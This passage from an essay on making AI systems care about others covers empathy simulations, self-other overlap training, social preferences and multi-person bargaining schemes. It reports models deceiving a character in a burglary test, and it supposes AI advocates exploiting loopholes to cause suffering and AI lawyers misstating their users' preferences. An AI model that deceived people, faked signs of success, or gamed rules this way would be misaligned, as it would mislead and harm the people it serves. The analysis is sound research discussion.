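Critics replied that the added part is where the difficulty lies. An advanced system will also understand what people mean by "not killing everyone", and someone could equally say that builders need only make it value that. Sotala has doubts of his own. Much human simulation relies on the fact that people have similar brains, and people still often get one another wrong. He also worries that a system might adopt the preferences of one person or a small group and ignore everybody else's. (How one system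 should balance several users is a separate problem.)

Simulations in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) illustrate how much depends on the added part. In one, two agents live on a row of five squares, and one of them, the partner, cannot leave the left end. The other agent can fetch food from the right end, then eat it or carry it to its partner. Both agents constantly use up energy, and the episode ends if either one's energy strays too far from its proper level. The free agent learns by trial and error to keep its own energy near that level.

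The partner also showed its energy level outwardly, as if through a facial expression. The free agent learned to read such expressions by practising on its own. Some free agents received only this information. For others, the researchers added the partner's estimated need to the agent's own need, with a weight of 0.5.

| What the free agent had | Average number of steps that both survived |
|---|---|
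| Information about its partner's need | 342 to 356 |
| Its partner's need added to its own | 2,147 |
| Both | 2,625 to 2,812 |

Information alone barely helped the partner. Once the free agent had a stake in its partner's need, reading that need correctly helped a great deal. When the agent had both the information and the stake but could not learn to read expressions, survival fell to between 1,125 and 1,182 steps. The weight of 0.5 plays the same role as the weight Ana gave to Ben's enjoyment when she decided whether to arrange his climb.

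The researchers built concern for each other into these agents. In this experiment, the free agent was trying to reduce the need it read in its partner's expression. Painting a contented expression on its partner would have served that purpose just as well as giving it food, but the simulation had no such action. In the paper's other experiments, the free agent's reward depended on its partner's real energy level, which the simulation supplied directly, so painting the face would have achieved nothing.

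### Whether concern follows from similarity

Some researchers have hoped that machines would come to care about others without anyone designing them to. In 2023 Beren Millidge argued that empathy arises by default in minds that learn what is rewarding. Such a mind stores similar situations in similar ways, and its own happiness is in many respects similar to someone else's. When it learns to value its own happiness, it should therefore come to value other people's to some extent too.

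*Against empathy-by-default* replies by comparing tofu and feta. They look alike and you can pick up both with a fork, but an adult who likes tofu doesn't necessarily like feta. A child who likes tofu and has never eaten feta might expect to like it, until the first bite. Similarly, someone who sees Ahmed eating tofu will tend to learn that Ahmed's meal doesn't fill her own stomach.

A toy calculation shows both sides of the dispute. Suppose a system predicts its reward by adding one number if anyone is eating tofu and a second number if the eater is itself. So far it has only eaten tofu alone, for a reward of 1, so it can't tell which number matters and settles on 0.5 for each. The first time it sees Ahmed eat tofu, it predicts a reward of 0.5, which is Millidge's spillover. But no reward comes, and after enough of Ahmed's meals the numbers become 0 and 1. The system still uses the same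 idea of tofu for both of them, but it no longer predicts a reward when Ahmed eats it.

One reader objected that young children depend on other people, so they might learn to value other people's well-being because it predicts their own. The essay's author answered that people easily drop what they learned in childhood once their situation changes. He was not allowed to drive as a boy, but he started driving without a second thought when he was old enough. He accepts that people care about one another, but argues that some specific evolved mechanism must produce this concern, so a machine without such a mechanism would not acquire it merely by modelling people well. This seems right for a system that keeps learning and whose only reward is its own.

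### Training away the difference between self and other

One way to keep the spillover would be to stop the system from drawing the distinction that destroys it. In late 2024, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues tried something like this with three language models in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. They took inspiration from brain research in which unusually altruistic people show more overlap between their responses to their own experiences and to other people's.

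The researchers gave each model pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they were about the model or somebody called Bob. In one pair, a thief needs to choose a room, and the thief is "you" in one sentence and Bob in the other. For each pair, they compared the model's internal activity at one layer and adjusted the model to reduce the difference.

They then told the model that it was in a house with Bob, a burglar, and that one room contained something cheap and another something expensive. In this scenario, both the model and Bob wanted to steal the expensive thing. Bob asked which room it was in, and the researchers counted the answer as deception if the model recommended the room with the cheap thing.

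| Model | Deceptive answers before training | When told to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The effect carried over unevenly to other stories. In a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving Bob altogether, but Mistral still deceived him in 99.7 per cent of its answers. The results cover only old models and a handful of closely related stories.

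The tests also concern honesty rather than care. Bob wants exactly what the model wants, so a model that answers him as it would answer itself will send him to the right room. Nobody tested a Bob with different tastes. If Ana treated Ben exactly as she treats herself, she would send him to the opera whether or not he likes it.

Carauleanu and colleagues checked that the models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. When the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, Mistral and Gemma always correctly identified where Bob would think it was, and CalmeRys did so 95 per cent of the time. That is reassuring, because a system that confused Ben with itself could not serve him. But if the system can still make the distinction, the tofu argument also applies here, because later training that rewards the system only for its own successes could teach it to use the distinction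 again.

Recent work suggests that many models make such a distinction without special training. *The Pain Axis* (2026) studied a direction in the internal activity of 25 language models that responds to harm. It responded more strongly to harm aimed at the model than to a user's suffering, by 1.03 on the paper's scale. Simpler systems that represent only the words gave differences between −0.44 and 0.30, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the gap. When users aimed the same insults at themselves instead of at the model, the response rose only about half as far above its level for neutral sentences, so the models separated the two cases only partly. The response was lower in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the kind of insult. These results do not show that the models feel anything.

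*Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticises the overlap method as driven mainly by intuition, and notes that it works only if researchers first find where a model represents itself and where it represents others. The 25 models give some hope of finding these representations, but a measurable difference between them may not be the one that governs how a model treats people.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

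Another recent method keeps self and other separate but evaluates both by the same standard. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026) describes agents that learn to predict their own rewards from what they see and do. Each agent then applies the same prediction method to what another agent sees and does, to estimate the reward it would have received in the other's place. Formulas for benevolence or fairness use this estimate where earlier systems used the other agent's actual reward.

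In one game, five agents get 1 point for each apple they eat, but the apples stop growing unless agents clean a river, which earns no points. Agents without any social preference rarely cleaned it. Agents that had access to one another's actual rewards and followed a purely benevolent formula earned 1,530 points between them, but the poorest agent got nothing, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning.

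Agents that used their own estimates, with a penalty for inequality and a forecast of how each agent would do in future, earned about 12 per cent less in total. Each of them ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The different formula explains part of this. But when both groups had the inequality penalty, the agents that used estimates still earned more than those that knew the actual rewards, and their poorest member got more than twice as much. In another game, where agents had to leave apples uneaten so that more would grow, the agents that knew the actual rewards earned more in total.

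The researchers also gave two of the five agents 2 points per apple, which made the others' estimates of their rewards wrong. The agents using these estimates still shared more evenly than those that knew the actual rewards, and their totals were similar. No version gave more apples to the agents that valued them more, even when everyone knew the actual rewards, so the experiment could not show how much harm the wrong estimates might do.

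The test was mild because all five agents liked apples. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover agents whose rewards come from different events. Ana and Ben differ in this way. If an assistant with Ana's tastes watched Ben on the sea cliff and applied its own reward model, it would score his day at 0, whereas Ana gave it an 8 after taking his tastes into account.

### Serving Ben or a representation of him

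An agent can thus misjudge someone's tastes and still be concerned with the right individual. Mohamed and colleagues' agents apply their estimates to what a particular neighbour sees and does, so the estimates are about how things are for that neighbour, even if they are inaccurate. Conversely, an assistant could predict Ben's tastes perfectly and serve only its own simulation.

Two tests help tell these cases apart. In the first, the assistant can make it look as though Ben had a good evening when he didn't. In the second, Ben stays at home while his duplicate in another city goes to a concert.

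| What the assistant aims at | Does a convincing false appearance count as success? | Does the duplicate's evening count as success? |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that say Ben heard the concert | Yes | Yes, if he writes |
| Ben's hearing the concert, in its world model | No | No, if the model keeps track of which man is Ben |
| The welfare of Ben's pattern, as Oesterheld defines it | No | No, because a pattern has a place and a time |
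| A computation of Ben enjoying the concert, as Kosoy and Appel would have it | No | Yes, unless the goal mentions a larger computation |
| The satisfaction of its present simulation of Ben | Yes | Yes |
| What Ben himself prefers, with the simulation as evidence | No | No, if the assistant asks the right man |

Self-other overlap is not in the table because it changes how a system represents Bob but doesn't give the system a goal concerning him.

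Only a goal about Ben in a world model, or in the world's physics, passes both tests, and Oesterheld's version is impossible to compute. An assistant can still use messages and simulations if it treats them as evidence. It could simulate Ben to guess what he would enjoy, ask him whether the guess is right, and check its world model to see whether he is likely to get it. The builder would also have to specify which man "Ben" refers to, perhaps as the person who wrote the letters in Ana's drawer. If the assistant later replaced its world model, it would need to make "Ben" refer to the same man in the new one, or it might go on sending tickets to whoever best fitted the old description.

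## Separate worlds for separate people

Ana wants Ben to hear a concert on Friday, but his sister may want him to stay home and rest. An assistant that serves all three cannot please everyone. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) treat this as a problem of social choice, which means combining many people's preferences into one decision. They think the standard way of training AI models on human feedback largely avoids this problem.

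Preferences about other people make the problem harder. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, calls a preference private if it concerns only one's own outcomes and "nosy" if it concerns other people's. The word suggests meddling, but the chapter also uses it for wanting others to be safe or treated fairly, so Ana's wish is nosy too.

The chapter illustrates the difficulty with an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which either Prude, Lewd or nobody reads a controversial book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man may decide about his own reading, Prude can choose not to read the book when the alternative is that nobody does, and Lewd can choose to read it when nobody else will. But both prefer Prude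 reading it to Lewd reading it, so there is an objection to every outcome. If each man cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude would not, and neither would mind.

### A universe for each person

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) suggests avoiding conflicts between people's values by giving each person a separate world. He divides the task of aligning AI with humanity into learning each person's values, combining them, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes someone will solve the first part, but thinks combining values is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests. He proposes that a superintelligent AI instead run a simulated universe for each person and keep adjusting it to that person's values. The other inhabitants could be "philosophical zombies", which behave like people but experience nothing. He thinks users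 should probably forget they are in a simulation.

Yampolskiy claims that this would be strictly better for everyone except those who want other people's values to be served less well. Ana doesn't want that, so the claim should hold for her. Suppose she posts the ticket in her universe and gets a delighted letter from a simulated Ben. She has all the evidence she could want that Ben enjoyed the concert, as she would in an experience machine, but no real person called Ben has heard one.

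The real Ben is in his own universe, presumably enjoying himself. If Ana wanted only for him to do well, her wish may come true without her knowing, like the brother's wish for his sister on Mars. But she can no longer do anything for him. If he would have loved this concert but never thinks to want it, she cannot give him a ticket.

Forgetting creates another problem. If a zombie wrote all Ana's letters for forty years, her wishes might gradually come to be about the zombie, just as they might come to be about a duplicate who had replaced Ben early on. Those wishes could then never come true, because a zombie cannot enjoy music.

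Yampolskiy does allow people to share a universe if they can accept a common set of values, and he gives them a "divorce" option. Sharing a universe would suit Ana and Ben, but they would have to compromise, and separate universes were meant to make that unnecessary. To measure how well each universe serves its user, he suggests collecting users' opinions both while they are inside and when they watch a recording from outside. Ana would probably praise Friday evening while inside and be appalled by the recording once she knew what the simulated Ben was.

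Ana's wish is about Ben, so people made to suit her would not help. Some people expect her to get over the wish. A comment on *We ideally want to move reality closer to the efficient frontier*, a short post about personal utopias, doubts that anyone would choose to spend long periods with today's humans instead of "people made bespoke for them". If these bespoke people have no experiences, Ana has nobody to be kind to. If they do, the owner of each universe has power over people whose lives can go badly.

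### Setting concern aside and bringing it back

Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesian physicalism, has proposed a less drastic arrangement. An AI would build each person a "private utopia", as isolated from the others as that person wanted, and people who agreed with one another could share one. She offered this as the least that a reasonable way of combining values would achieve. A critic asked what would stop a large group from agreeing to punish a simulation of someone they hated. Kosoy answered with a two-round bargaining procedure whose first round leaves out what people want for one another.

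Each person *i* has a set of possible experience histories, *X*ᵢ. Another set, *Y*, covers everything else that people care about but that none of them can observe directly. Each person's utility function scores complete combinations of everyone's experiences and the unobserved facts. The *denosing operator* *D*ᵢ changes person *i*'s function like this:

(*D*ᵢ*u*)(*x*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ, *y*) = max over *x*′ of *u*(*x*ᵢ, *x*′, *y*)

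Here *x*ᵢ is person *i*'s experience history, *x*₋ᵢ is everyone else's, and *x*′ ranges over all the histories the others could have had. The operator scores an outcome as though the others were having whatever experiences person *i* would most like them to have, regardless of what actually happens to them.

The procedure then goes as follows:

1. Everyone bargains using the changed functions. If they fail to agree, everybody dies. (Kosoy assumes that without an agreed AI, one with alien goals would kill everyone.)
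2. The outcome of this round is only provisional. Each person scores it with his original function, and these scores become what he will get if the second round fails.
3. Everyone bargains again, using the original functions.

For example, suppose Ana can work or sleep on her train, and Ben can go to the concert or see a film. Ana gets 6 from working and 5 from sleeping, and 3 more if Ben hears the concert. Ben gets 6 from the film and 5 from the concert, and 3 more if Ana sleeps, because he thinks she works too hard. Death is worth 0 to both.

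| Ana | Ben | Ana's original utility | Ben's original utility | Ana's utility in round one | Ben's utility in round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Sees the film | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Works | Hears the concert | 9 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Sleeps | Sees the film | 5 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Sleeps | Hears the concert | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In round one, Ana gets 9 for working, whatever Ben does, because the operator assumes that he is at the concert. Their concern for each other no longer affects their choices. They agree that she will work and he will see the film, which is what each would choose in a private universe.

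This is worth only 6 to each of them by their original functions, so neither will accept less than 6 in round two. If Ana sleeps and Ben goes to the concert, both get 8. Each of the other two changes would leave one of them with 5. They therefore agree to the first change, and Ana's wish comes true because she had something to offer in return. If Ben hadn't cared whether she slept, he would have seen the film.

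In this example, they would have reached the same agreement by bargaining once with their original functions. The first round makes a difference when somebody is hostile. Suppose Carl hates Ben. Carl's life is worth 6 to him if Ben has a miserable evening and 1 if Ben has a pleasant one. For Ben, a pleasant evening is worth 6 and a miserable one 1. John Nash's bargaining rule maximises the product of what the parties gain compared with failing to agree, which here means death. If Carl and Ben bargain once under this rule, they toss a coin for Ben's evening. The coin toss gives each of them 3.5 on average, and 3.5 × 3.5 is more than 6 × 1. With six people like Carl, Ben would be certain to have a miserable evening.

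Kosoy recognised that Nash's rule could be dangerous for anyone whom millions of people hate. She thought the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule was safer because it roughly maximises the gain of whoever does worst relative to the best he could have hoped for. In this example, the result would still be a coin toss however many enemies Ben had. That is better, but Ben would still have an even chance of a miserable evening just because somebody wanted him to have one.

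Under the two-round procedure, Carl's function gives 6 in the first round whatever happens to Ben, so Ben gets his pleasant evening. In the second round, Ben can refuse anything worth less than 6 to him, so Carl could make him miserable only by offering something Ben valued enough to accept.

### What the operator takes for granted

Ana's function and Ben's both contain the same history of Ben's experiences. The formula therefore treats what Ben experiences as a fact common to both of them, and so assumes the other-minds claim. If a person cared only about her own experiences, her function would not depend on other people's histories, and the operator would leave it unchanged. So the operator removes something only if people have preferences about one another that go beyond their own experience.

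The formula doesn't specify what an experience is. In the usual mathematics of learning agents, which Kosoy mentions, a history is a sequence of actions and observations, so the procedure could not distinguish Lewis's robot from a man with a toothache unless *Y* included the difference.

It also matters who takes part in the bargaining. Ana's future niece has no history in the formula, so her experiences presumably belong to *Y*, which the operator doesn't change. Ana's concern for her niece would then count in both rounds, while her concern for Ben counts only in the second. That seems sensible, since Ben can bargain for himself and the niece can't. Kosoy also considered an "amplified" version for people with extreme views, which would assume the best about *Y* as well. In the first round, that version would remove these people's concern even for those who had no one else to represent them.

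### Objections to the procedure

One critic imagined a user, Carl, who wants to live through all of Ben's worst experiences in every detail. The suffering would be part of Carl's own history, which the operator holds fixed. The first round would grant Carl's wish, and in the second Ben would be horrified but unable to stop it. If the procedure instead let the copy of Ben inside Carl's experience choose for itself, Carl would have to live through Ben's happiest fantasies.

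Kosoy replied that a version of infra-Bayesian physicalism might avoid this by excluding the running of other users' minds from a person's preferences. In the first round, almost anything Carl saw would then count as Ben's suffering, so nobody would need to make a suffering copy of Ben. She admitted she was unsure, because the theory had its own difficulty with the rule about running fewer computations.

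The critic then asked what if Carl referred to Ben indirectly. Carl might want to watch someone suffer in circumstances that gave strong evidence that the person was really Ben. A blank screen would not satisfy that wish, and Carl could express it without mentioning Ben's mind in detail. Forbidding indirect references altogether would be hard, because Ana needs them too. She identifies Ben as the man who played her the recording. If the AI can use her description to find him and send him a ticket, it can use a similar description from Carl to hurt him.

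Kosoy would include only people alive when the AI is launched, because the AI cannot reliably identify anyone else and does not need anyone else's consent. Future people would depend on the goodwill of those users. The critic asked what would happen if 90 per cent of users wanted to let future people join later rounds, but the other 10 per cent agreed only if they kept their own power. If a tenth of the remaining power went to people who insisted on keeping it in each round, they would hold about 65 per cent of all the power after ten rounds.

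Kosoy answered that the original bargain would decide everything at once, with no later rounds, and that the 10 per cent would keep roughly their 10 per cent. The critic largely accepted this, reasoning that the original bargain should already include any better arrangement for future people. But it would include one only if enough of the present users cared about future people.

The procedure also depends on knowing what people really want, and they have reasons to lie. Kosoy suggested giving everyone an AI lawyer, so that nobody would gain by being a better negotiator. Another critic pointed out that a lawyer might claim that acceptable outcomes were worse than death in order to get a better deal. If too many lawyers did this, there would be no agreement and everyone would die. Kind people could cause the same problem as selfish ones, for example if Ana's lawyer said she would rather die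 than let Ben miss the concert.

### If people care only a little about strangers

Kosoy thinks private utopias would come close to what most people want, because people care little about what happens far away, though they may pretend to care more. Even if she is right, a little concern can matter a great deal when many people share it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can spend it on simulations of himself or on something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values a galaxy of self-simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy strangers.

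Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and each values a galaxy spent on happy strangers a thousandth as much as one spent on himself. Each gets 1 unit of value if everyone spends his galaxy on himself, but 1,000 units if they all spend their galaxies on happy strangers. So even people who are almost entirely selfish would be much better off, by their own standards, if they pooled their resources. Each would still prefer to keep his own galaxy while the others gave theirs up, so they would need taxes or some other way to enforce the agreement. Forethought adds that the result depends on the shape of people's preferences and fails, for example, if people spend a fixed share of their resources on each kind of good, whatever the price.

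The calculation assumes that people place almost no value on one another's self-simulations, so it covers general concern for strangers but not friendship. A million people may each care slightly that happy civilisations exist, but perhaps only ten care whether Ben hears a concert. If those ten also valued it at a thousandth of what they could buy for themselves, pooling would give each only a hundredth of a unit. Ana's concern has to be strong because so few people share it.

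Forethought also warns that people could share bad goals, such as sadism. If a million people each wanted some group to suffer but would give up only a little for it, then by the same calculation they would have reason to pool their galaxies and make it happen.

### Hostile wishes

A discussion of *The ELYSIUM Proposal* considers what hostile wishes could do even with good rules. The proposal gives each person an AI advocate that builds a personal utopia, with rules against unwanted torture and against using a utopia as a weapon.

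One critic imagines Bob, who wishes nobody any harm but believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve is a heretic. Bob's advocate may not torture anyone, and may create a mind only if that mind would enthusiastically consent. So it designs OldSteve, a person Steve might have become in other circumstances. OldSteve consents because he believes he has a duty to exist, and he suffers terribly because of how his mind works. Steve regards him as a version of himself and is horrified. The critic argues that nobody has broken a rule, and that closing this loophole would not help much because an advocate cleverer than the people who wrote the rules would find another.

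A defender of the proposal answered with a "cosmic block", which would prevent Bob's advocate from knowing that Steve exists. The critic objected that this would mean deleting a large part of people's memories. The defender conceded that the advocate might still create and mistreat somebody very like Steve. A simpler objection in Ana's case is that if her advocate cannot know that Ben exists, it can't do anything for him either.

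The critic suggested giving each person some influence over which preferences an AI adopts about her. She might still not get everything she wants, but a powerful AI would be less likely to want to hurt her. The table compares the proposals. It assumes that Ben has the final say over preferences about himself, although the critic asked only for some influence.

| Procedure | Ana's wish that Ben hear the concert | Carl's wish that Ben suffer |
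|---|---|---|
| One round of bargaining | Counts | Counts |
| Kosoy's two rounds | Counts in the second round | Counts in the second round, but Ben can refuse |
| A cosmic block | Does not count | Does not count, though Carl's advocate may hurt someone similar |
| Ben decides which preferences about him an AI adopts | Counts if Ben accepts it | Does not count if Ben rejects it |

Only the last procedure lets the AI adopt Ana's wish and ignore Carl's from the start. It suits a friendship in which Ana wants for Ben what he would want for himself, but it would let Ben block some wishes that many people think a good friend should have. If he were drinking himself to death, he could tell her AI to drop her wish for him to be sober. Ben could also reject only those preferences that the AI recognised as being about him. If Carl said only that he wanted shy men who love Brahms to suffer, Ben might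 have no say.
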